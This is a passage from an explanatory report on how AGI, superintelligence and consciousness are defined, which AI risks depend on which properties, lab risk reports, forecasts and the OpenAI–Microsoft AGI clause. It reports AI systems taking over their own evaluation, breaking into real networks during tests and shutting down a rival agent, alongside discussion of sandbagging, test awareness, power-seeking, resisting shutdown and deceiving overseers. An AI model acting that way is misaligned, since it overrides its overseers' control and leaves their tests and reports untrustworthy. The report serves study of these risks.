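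Another way to exclude the table is to require that a system avoid explosive growth in the possibilities it must search or store. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon saw this as the central task of intelligence. Block observes that anyone who adds this requirement concedes the main point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also doubts that it would work as a definition, because human brains may only postpone the explosion long enough to get by, in which case a strict version would exclude people too.

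People who want "AGI" to mean a machine that thinks need some condition that excludes a gigantic table of stored answers. Those who only want to know what a machine can do may accept such a table as intelligent, as Legg and Hutter do. In practice, both groups need to know whether a system worked out its answers, because one that recalled them may fail on the next case.

Whether AGI requires understanding depends on what "understanding" means. If it means being able to explain, apply and extend what one has read, almost any broad definition of AGI requires a good deal of it, and tests can measure it. If it means what the man in Searle's Chinese room lacks, a system could perform any task without it, and tests of performance could not detect it.

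### Experience without generality, and generality without experience

Consciousness doesn't seem to need much general ability. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Venkatesh Rao assumes that there is something it is like to be a salamander, whose brain is "neither super, nor general". The choice of species is arbitrary, as Rao says, and a reader who doubts that salamanders are conscious can substitute a bat or a newborn baby.

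The opposite case is a superintelligence that designs drugs, proves theorems and writes moving accounts of grief but has no conscious experience. Bostrom's definition allows for such a system, but being able to imagine one doesn't make it likely. Somebody who knows little physics can imagine an electric current without a magnetic field, but no such current exists. Similarly, the abilities that make a system superintelligent might always bring experience with them, even though experience isn't part of the definition.

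People who think consciousness comes from performing the right functions have some reason to expect this. In their view, a state is conscious because of its role in the system, whatever the system is made of. Rao describes a thought experiment that supports their view, in which engineers replace a salamander's neurons one by one with silicon circuits that do the same job. If the salamander's experience disappeared along the way, it would do so without any change in how the brain functioned. Rao finds no good reason why the experience must disappear or why it must remain.

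Others think consciousness depends on biology. Searle thinks it requires the brain's causal powers, and other theories tie it to the organization of a living body. Someone who holds such a view can object that the salamander experiment assumes too much, since a chip that passes on the right signals may not do everything a living cell does. If biology is necessary, any superintelligence running on ordinary computers would have no experiences.

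In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel says that AI might or might not be as richly conscious as people within five to thirty years, and that experts do not know which.

Asking language models whether they are conscious doesn't help much. Scott Alexander explains in *The New AI Consciousness Paper* that the models learn from text by people who describe their experiences, while companies train them to deny having any, so neither answer is very credible. *The state of AI consciousness research*, a survey from August 2026, describes an attempt to get around this problem, in which Berg and colleagues adjusted internal features linked to deception in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model claimed to have experiences in 16% of responses when they strengthened those features and in 96% when they suppressed them. This counts against the idea that the model is deliberately pretending to have experiences,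 but suppressing deception may simply bring out a habit of claiming them that it absorbed from human writing.

### Indicators of consciousness

Researchers can instead look at how a system works. Butlin, Long and colleagues set out a method for this in a 2023 report and refined it in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). They identify the properties that each leading scientific theory of consciousness requires, then check whether an AI system has them. The two papers derive 14 of these properties, called indicators. If performing the right functions is enough for consciousness, a system with more indicators is a better candidate for it.

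One of the theories holds that the brain has a "global workspace". Many specialized processes run in parallel and compete to place information in it, and whatever gets in becomes available to all the others. The corresponding indicators are a limited-capacity workspace and a way of broadcasting its contents.

Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded in 2023, and again in a later paper, that no AI system then was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with many of the indicators. Since then, evidence for some indicators has grown. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a small set of internal representations that functions like a global workspace. When they disabled it while the model was writing a vivid first-person account of experience, the language became flat and mechanical. The same happened when the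 model was describing another character's experience, so the result may reflect a style of writing more than the model's view of itself.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark. Nobody designed the workspace, and training did not explicitly encourage it. Dehaene and Naccache think it appeared because it is useful for flexible planning. If so, developers who aim only at capability may produce indicators of consciousness by accident. Reviewers at Eleos AI, an organization that studies AI welfare, were more cautious about calling the structure a global workspace.

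Theories like this one mainly explain how information becomes available for reasoning and report. Alexander doubts that they explain experience itself, so even a clear fit with the theory may not show that a system has experiences. Philosophers also disagree about how much this limitation matters, because some deny that there is anything further to explain.

Several groups have tried to turn such evidence into probabilities. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combined a range of theories and found that the evidence was against 2024 language models being conscious, though not decisively, and much more strongly against simpler AI systems being conscious. In forthcoming work described in the August survey, a coding agent similar to Claude Code scored only a little below fish and bees for properties that theories associate with consciousness.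 That score is not the probability that the agent is conscious, because the theories may be wrong.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), by Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, is the most recent of these assessments. It sorts theories by what each takes to be critical for consciousness: behavior, computation, the physical pattern of cause and effect, the organization of a living organism, or the organism's relation to its environment. It then combines a person's confidence in each kind of theory with the evidence about a particular system.

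The probability someone assigns to a model being conscious can depend heavily on which theory of consciousness they favor. In a simplified example, two people agree that a model has a 70% chance of having the right computational organization and no chance of being organized like an organism. One is 80% confident that consciousness depends on computation and 20% confident that it depends on being organized like an organism, which gives a probability of consciousness of 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. The other has the opposite confidence and gets 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. When Chandaria and colleagues varied the weight given to each theory and the interpretation of the evidence, their results for current language models ranged from below 1% to about 80%. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the results are to assumptions and is not an estimate of the true probability.

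Chandaria and colleagues regard consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle, but they find that the indicators of consciousness overlap closely with features that general intelligence needs. More capable systems may therefore become better candidates for consciousness. They acknowledge that this part of their argument is highly contested. It also depends on which theories of consciousness are right, because if consciousness has a purely biological requirement, better software would not help a system meet it.

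### Whether fear of AGI assumes an inner life

Rao uses the concept of experience to attack the idea that AGI poses a special danger. In outline, the argument is:

1. Words such as "intelligence" and "intention" make proper sense only for something that has experiences.
2. People who fear AGI ignore this condition and extrapolate from a feature they can measure, such as how many moves ahead a program looks.
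3. They take growth in that feature for growth in intelligence, and assume that sentience and intentions grow with it.
4. They then combine these traits into an imagined being, which they call AGI or superintelligence and tacitly credit with an inner life.
5. Their predictions about what this being would do are therefore nonsense.

Rao is right that one measurement can't stand in for intelligence. A printed bus schedule can extend a thousand steps ahead, but nobody considers it intelligent. Some fears also do depend on imagining a humanlike inner life, such as the fear that a machine will resent its makers.

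The first step is much weaker. A chess program beats people whether or not it experiences anything, and someone in a LessWrong discussion of *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* asks why the same could not be true in politics or war. *Responding to Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* goes through danger scenarios by the AI researchers Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo. Ngo's scenario may be wrong, but none of its steps mentions sentience. Training rewards a model for success on many tasks, the model comes to represent the outcomes that earn reward, and it later pursues them over longer periods and on a larger scale.

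Rao also argues that a model trained on internet text cannot have a coherent experience of a world, because the text is a junk heap that "isn't about anything". He thinks a robot with a body and a location might do better. Steven Byrnes answers in the LessWrong discussion that if capable agents need robot bodies, people will eventually train AI in robot bodies. Rao's examples were GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. Later language models have learned to operate computers and carry out long tasks without bodies, so either they have experiences or acting effectively doesn't require any. Rao could reply that newer models get some of the structure that text lacks from trial-and-error training in software. He already allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. But then newer models would no longer face the obstacle he described.

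A system could behave in the ways Cotra and Ngo fear even if it had goals only in the behavioral sense. For example, a system with the goal of keeping a factory running may resist being switched off because that would stop the factory, even if it feels no dread.

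## Which of these properties each kind of risk depends on

Two dangers that people often discuss as if they would arrive together with AGI depend on different properties. An AI needs goals to resist being shut down, but it doesn't need feelings. It needs neither to help a criminal break into a hospital's computers.

In the table, "enough" means the property could create the risk by itself, and "needed" means the risk could hardly arise without it. Agency here doesn't require a goal that outlasts the task.

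| Risk | Narrow skill | Generality | Superhuman level | Agency | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse in cyberattacks or biology | Enough | Not needed, but adds to the risk | Not needed, but adds to the risk | Not needed, but adds to the risk | Not needed |
| Loss of human control | Not enough | Needed to some extent | Needed in some tasks, unless there are very many systems | Needed | Not needed |
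| Mass job loss | Enough for single occupations | Needed, in one system or in many together | Not needed | Needed within each job | Not needed |
| Concentration of power | Can be enough | Not needed, but adds to the risk | Not needed if rivals are weaker | Not needed, but adds to the risk | Not needed |
| Mistreatment of AI systems | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Possibly enough | Needed on most views |

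### Misuse, jobs, power and mistreatment

Anthropic at first withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public because of one skill, hacking. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that the model could have given any customer ways to break into every major operating system and browser. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had models of this class in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Anthropic didn't have to decide whether Mythos was an AGI before withholding it. Mythos is a general model, so the case doesn't show that a narrow program could become as good at hacking, but the hacking would be just as dangerous if the model could do nothing else.

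A program that could only design dangerous viruses would be a similar threat. It wouldn't have to outperform the best virologists, because an untrained terrorist could gain a lot from an ordinary virologist's advice. Greater skill would make worse attacks possible, a general system could also help the terrorist buy equipment and avoid detection, and an agent would let one criminal run many attacks at once, but none of these properties is necessary for serious harm. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two longtime skeptics of predicted technological catastrophes doubt that AI is close to consciousness or to acting on its own motives, but they accept that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware.

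Narrow software can eliminate an occupation, but the people who lose their jobs can look for other work. Mass job loss requires machines that can do most of that other work too. One general system could do it, and so could thousands of narrow ones, though developers would probably take longer to build them. The machines wouldn't have to be better than people, since an employer may prefer a program that does slightly worse work at a twentieth of the cost. They would need enough agency to finish most of a job unsupervised, because otherwise each would still need a person to supervise it.

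A single skill may also be enough to concentrate power. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could in theory have exploited the software flaws Mythos found instead of helping others repair them. Such an advantage is relative to what rivals have, so an army of merely competent machines could be decisive against a country without one. Generality and agency add to the danger because machines with both could replace soldiers and officials. Rulers have always needed these people, who can refuse orders, and replacing them all would remove that check. The machines wouldn't need goals of their own, and a ruler would prefer that they had none.

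On most views, people can mistreat a machine only if it has experiences, regardless of its skill, so a conscious machine with the abilities of a salamander would have a stronger claim to protection than an unconscious superintelligence. However, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, suggests that planning and strategic awareness might themselves be grounds for moral concern, or might occur together with whatever is. In the first case, some form of agency could be enough for moral concern.

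Consciousness could affect the other risks indirectly. For instance, people may hesitate to shut down a system they believe is conscious, whether or not it is.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, set out the case for fearing loss of control as a complete argument, with a probability for each premise. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and all the premises concern what will happen by 2070.

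1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage in total (65%).
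5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable and raised it to more than 10% a year later. Someone who now regards the first premise as certain but keeps Carlsmith's original figures for the rest would get 8%.

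The argument requires the machine to have only three properties, all in its first premise, which are advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A system has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to represent what the system would gain from power over people, including what would happen if they tried to turn it off. AlphaGo plans but isn't strategically aware, because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't necessarily planning in this sense, since it may not be choosing its words to achieve any objective.

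Carlsmith says that these conditions don't require human-level AI, superintelligence or AGI, and none of the premises refers to experience. Planning and strategic awareness matter because instrumental convergence leads a system to seek power only if it can work out how power would help it achieve its objective. Carlsmith contrasts such power-seeking with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or outwit the people cleaning it up. An AI system that doesn't seek power can also do great harm, but it won't resist when people try to stop it.

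The definition is deliberately broad. It doesn't require objectives to be long-term or constant, so it includes systems that plan only within a task and then stop, and Carlsmith accepts that some qualifying systems might not be very threatening. This makes the first premise easier to satisfy but leaves more for the later ones to establish. For example, a system that is superb at hacking but has no other advanced skill could satisfy the first premise, yet it would have great difficulty disempowering humanity, so the fifth premise seems to require a wider range of skills than the first.

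Some recent events resemble the fourth premise on a small scale. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He says the main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The skeptics in Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Both descriptions may be accurate. Carlsmith's premise requires unintended power-seeking that results from a problem with the system's objectives, and an excessive pursuit of a test score could be such a problem. But the agents' lack of wider ambition is a large difference,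 because they would have had little reason to continue once they had the score.

### How much breadth and how much skill

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that lacks one of the three is easier to control. AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow, and it takes no action on its predictions. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot may be general and intelligent, but people decide what to do with its answers.

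*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, reserves "full" AGI for a system that can autonomously do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, a standard no human meets. As an alternative, Aguirre describes "tool AI", which would combine narrow systems with general ones of about human level, under guaranteed human control.

Generality matters for control because gaining and keeping power involve many kinds of work. An AI that could only hack might shut down a country's power stations, but engineers could disconnect and repair them, and the AI couldn't bribe or persuade anyone to stop the repairs. But the three properties don't have to occur in a single model. Carlsmith allows advanced capabilities to come from many smaller systems working together. If a planning program directed one model that hacks, another that trades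 and a third that writes persuasive messages, the whole system could have all three properties, and an inspector who checked each part separately might not find any part that had all three.

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, assumes a system that can do roughly anything a person working remotely can do, without requiring superhuman skill. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so the computers used for training could then run many copies. Karnofsky estimates, based on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, that they could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the number of people who work at Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These copies could then earn money to pay for more copies.

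The estimate depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. If each needs ten times as much as Karnofsky assumes, there will be a tenth as many copies, which would still be tens of millions. A more serious limitation is that Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies work together against humanity, and considers only whether they could win. Karnofsky responds to the objection that people could unplug the servers by saying that the copies might recruit human allies to rent other servers for them, or deceive a company about what its servers were doing. This is plausible for a large population of skilled workers, though they would have to avoid detection while they were still few enough for people to stop.

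Carlsmith's argument requires AI that performs better than humans at some important tasks, while Karnofsky's requires a great many copies of an AI that performs at human level in nearly all remote work. The table therefore lists large numbers of copies as a substitute for superhuman performance. Both arguments, like Aguirre's, also require agency.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI isn't a milestone, and that a company's announcement of it should change nothing for businesses or governments. They contrast it with the first atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and its use immediately affected the war and world politics. There is no similarly clear test for AGI, and they don't expect it to cause a comparable shock.

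They argue in part that capability is different from power, because what an AI system can do to the world depends on the access people give it and on the defenses around it. Carlsmith concedes a related point about the argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that economic impact depends on adoption. Electricity and computers took decades to spread because companies had to develop products, retrain workers and reorganize. People also move to tasks that machines haven't taken over, so even a system that outperformed people at most of today's valuable work might not cause sudden mass unemployment. They see no critical level of capability beyond which people can't remain in control. Since a system's effects depend so much on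 what people do with it, they think people can call it AGI because of its effects only in retrospect.

The best reply concerns AI research, where developers can adopt their own systems immediately. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts METR's range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If progress doubles in speed, safety researchers have six months to prepare for advances that would otherwise have taken a year.

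This estimate warrants caution because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz, who takes the acceleration very seriously, also suggests in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Anthropic's improvement may partly reflect catching up with OpenAI. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. But even the bottom of METR's range is a substantial acceleration, and it comes from systems that many definitions would not count as AGI.

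Rapid progress inside a laboratory makes it less certain that society will have decades to adapt to each level of capability before the next one arrives. It doesn't refute the argument about the wider economy, since hospitals and banks would still have to reorganize.

AI systems can also gain access that nobody meant to give them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. These cases show that a system's capabilities can have effects before anyone adopts it for real work. They also support Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the environment, because a correct setup would have kept the models off the internet.

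The claim that AI risk has no sharp threshold is probably right, but governments can still set one. A town can decide in advance how high a river must be before people leave, even though there is no exact depth at which it becomes dangerous. A government can likewise choose a level of hacking skill that requires stronger safeguards, even if nothing special happens at exactly that level.

### How laboratories assess risk

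AI developers already set such levels for separate capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, as well as "High" for AI self-improvement. Astra is a successor to the model that prompted the AGI claims of September 2026. A sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, received the same ratings in the other areas but did not reach "High" for self-improvement. To assess self-improvement, OpenAI tested whether the models could find out why a research experiment had failed, write faster programs for its chips and reduce the training time of a small language model. A model can therefore cross one threshold without crossing another, and developers can assess each capability without deciding whether the model is AGI.

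An assessment covers behavior as well as abilities, because two equally able models may behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether agents bypass explicit restrictions, conceal obstacles from users or carry out unauthorized requests from other agents. OpenAI also monitors models during training and real use, and has other AI agents try to provoke misbehavior.

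Tendencies are harder to establish than abilities. One break-in proves that a model can hack, but a thousand honest answers don't prove that it will be honest when it has more to gain from lying. Models may also recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI expected this to make them behave better, but in one study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Test awareness can therefore distort results in either direction. It can also affect tests of ability. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills.

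Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) combines both kinds of evidence with an assessment of safeguards. Its argument about misalignment (harmful behavior that developers didn't intend) includes claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent the more likely kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction, because its models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests.

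In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment of the misalignment argument. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic has since given six METR employees much wider access.

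A safety argument that relies on limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. A model's tendencies matter less while it is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Once it is strong enough, safety depends on its tendencies and the safeguards around it, which were the parts of the argument that reassured the reviewers least. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

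The limits on capability may not last long. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Waiting for AGI, or testing one ability at a time

A model can be dangerous without being an AGI. One that can't store new memories fails the AGI checklist of Hendrycks and colleagues, but it could still be an excellent hacker. An assessor who waited for AGI before acting would have had no reason to delay Mythos. An assessor could also make the opposite error and treat the arrival of AGI as strong evidence about loss of control. Loss of control requires agency, and if Chen and colleagues are right, an oracle that only answers questions can be an AGI.

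Testing abilities separately avoids these mistakes but can miss what happens when abilities combine. Suppose an attack has five stages, from finding a security flaw to hiding the stolen money, and a model succeeds at each stage half the time. If the stages are independent and the model gets one attempt at each, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. Raising each success rate to 90% makes the attack about 19 times as likely to succeed, at 59%, although no single rate has doubled. An assessor who only raises an alarm when an ability reaches 95% would not raise one here.

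Interactions between systems can also reveal behavior that tests of a single system would miss, however thoroughly those tests cover programming or reasoning. The Japanese technology site ITmedia describes an Anthropic experiment in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations. Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent.

The harm in the four break-ins during Anthropic's security tests came from a similar combination of hacking skill, willingness to attack and an accidental internet connection. The exercise called for the first two, since it included attacking computers inside a simulation. Evaluators can look for such combinations by having models carry out whole simulated attacks, with other agents present and realistic mistakes in the setup. They can't safely stage a real attempt to take control of a country, so for that risk they have to rely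 on smaller experiments and judgement about how the parts would combine.

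## How definitions shape forecasts, contracts and laws

Forecasters, lawyers and legislators must define in advance the event they are predicting, writing into a contract or forbidding, whereas a laboratory can test a model's hacking skill without deciding whether the model is an AGI. Changes in the definition have moved forecasts by decades, and for several years OpenAI's obligations to Microsoft depended partly on what counted as AGI.

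### One survey, two dates

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a survey from the autumn of 2023. They asked 1,714 AI researchers when it would be feasible that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for every task, but only by 2116 for every occupation. (Both dates come from averaging the respondents' probability curves, so neither is the median researcher's answer.)

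These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is either one complicated task or a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for full automation should be no later than the date for tasks. The date for tasks had moved 13 years earlier in the year before the survey, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were launched, but asking about occupations instead of tasks made the date 69 years later.

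Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem more distant. Some people may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility. The gap therefore doesn't measure the effect of the definition alone.

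Even the form of the answer affected the forecasts. On the tasks question, people who gave a year for each of several probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for each of several years put it 34 years away. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) mentions a more extreme case, a 2023 survey on existential risk in which rewording a question changed the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000.

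The gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations predates the 2023 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports an earlier survey that put a 50% chance of full automation of occupations 122 years away, compared with about 45 years for every task. Anyone citing either survey can make AI researchers seem to expect fast or slow progress by choosing which answer to quote.

The 2023 figures are now mostly of historical interest as predictions. The combined forecast was that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations came less than three years after the forecast.

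### More careful milestones

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a much more detailed definition of AGI. The system had to be commercially available and cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labor. It also had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

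The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most members of its panel would agree that such a system existed, and in what year they would agree if they did. It did not ask when the system would exist. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at only 0.8 × 50% = 40%. Based on the experts' other answers, which included a 75% chance of agreement by 2065 if it happened at all, that person's overall estimate would reach 50% in about 2057.

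A footnote instead describes the forecast as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version requires more skill but drops the cost limit and the need for agreement. Experts still argue about whether AGI has arrived, so agreement could take a long time.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids the term AGI and predicts separate milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. Another milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is a system that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown,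 and they give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 50% by 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
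| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Definitions can't explain all the disagreement in the table. Beating top experts at virtually everything requires more skill than the institute's definition of AGI does, so it should come later, but Lifland and colleagues expect it about two decades sooner. The cost limit and the wait for agreement may explain part of the gap. Most of it is probably real disagreement about the speed of progress, increased by evidence that appeared after the institute's survey. The largest influence on the November forecast was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models.

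Such disagreements are easier to see when forecasters use the same milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, so the change to 2027 reflects new evidence rather than a different milestone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz uses the same milestone and gives it a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He also lists other events people may mean when they talk about AI timelines, such as the point after which human decisions no longer matter, AI visibly taking charge, and everyone being dead.

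The milestones still leave some room for argument. No company is likely to face the exact choice that defines the Superhuman AI Researcher, so somebody will have to judge what a company would prefer. The wording for the broader system has also changed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) required it to be at least as good as top experts at virtually all *cognitive* tasks. The November definition omits "cognitive". Read literally, that would add plumbing and surgery, though the same post describes the system as able to automate all white-collar work.

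A clear question doesn't guarantee good evidence for the answer. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who complained that METR's redacted report "is missing too much".

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, the companies planned for Microsoft to license OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technologies. OpenAI later explained that its commercial terms with Microsoft excluded AGI, and that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI as defined in its charter. The board could therefore cut off a major investor's access to new technology by making a judgement about "most economically valuable work", and that judgement could depend on whether the board counted wages or hours.

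In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test is easier to apply than the charter's wording, but different systems would qualify. A narrow program that designed extremely profitable drugs could pass, while a system that outperformed people at nearly all work might fail if competitors with similar systems drove prices down.

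OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI.

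OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but the panel still needed a standard, and the announcement didn't give one. If OpenAI owed Microsoft a fifth of $30 billion in yearly revenue, an AGI verdict two years earlier would have saved it $12 billion. Both companies would therefore have had good reason to argue over which tests the panel used and whether a model could keep its notes during them.

The panel lost this role six months later. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft has a non-exclusive license to models and products through 2032. The announcement never mentions AGI, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone. Before the new terms, a formal declaration of AGI could have started the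 process for ending the payments. When Greg Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" that September, his claim did not affect them.

A date and a dollar cap are crude substitutes for AGI because they don't track what the technology can do. They also don't serve the original clause's purpose, which was to keep an investor from controlling a technology that OpenAI thought might transform the world. But both companies can easily verify whether the 2030 date has been reached.

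### "Super Intelligence" in American law

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, justifies the name by what "today's frontier systems" can do, but its definition covers everything that an existing statute calls artificial intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the statute, which defines AI as a machine-based system that can pursue human-defined objectives by making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition includes spam filters and programs that suggest films.

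This is far broader than the word's usual meaning. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes the ethicist Simon Coghlan, who thinks the new name exaggerates what AI can do now, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls it "just marketing".

The order has little immediate legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the order changes no statute, places no duties on private parties and has no penalties. But the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition of AI, which only Congress can adopt. If Congress replaced the current definition with one that covered only the most advanced systems, laws that rely on it might no longer apply to simpler ones, such as a program that helps an agency screen benefit claims. People whose claims are screened that way could then lose the protection of those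 laws.

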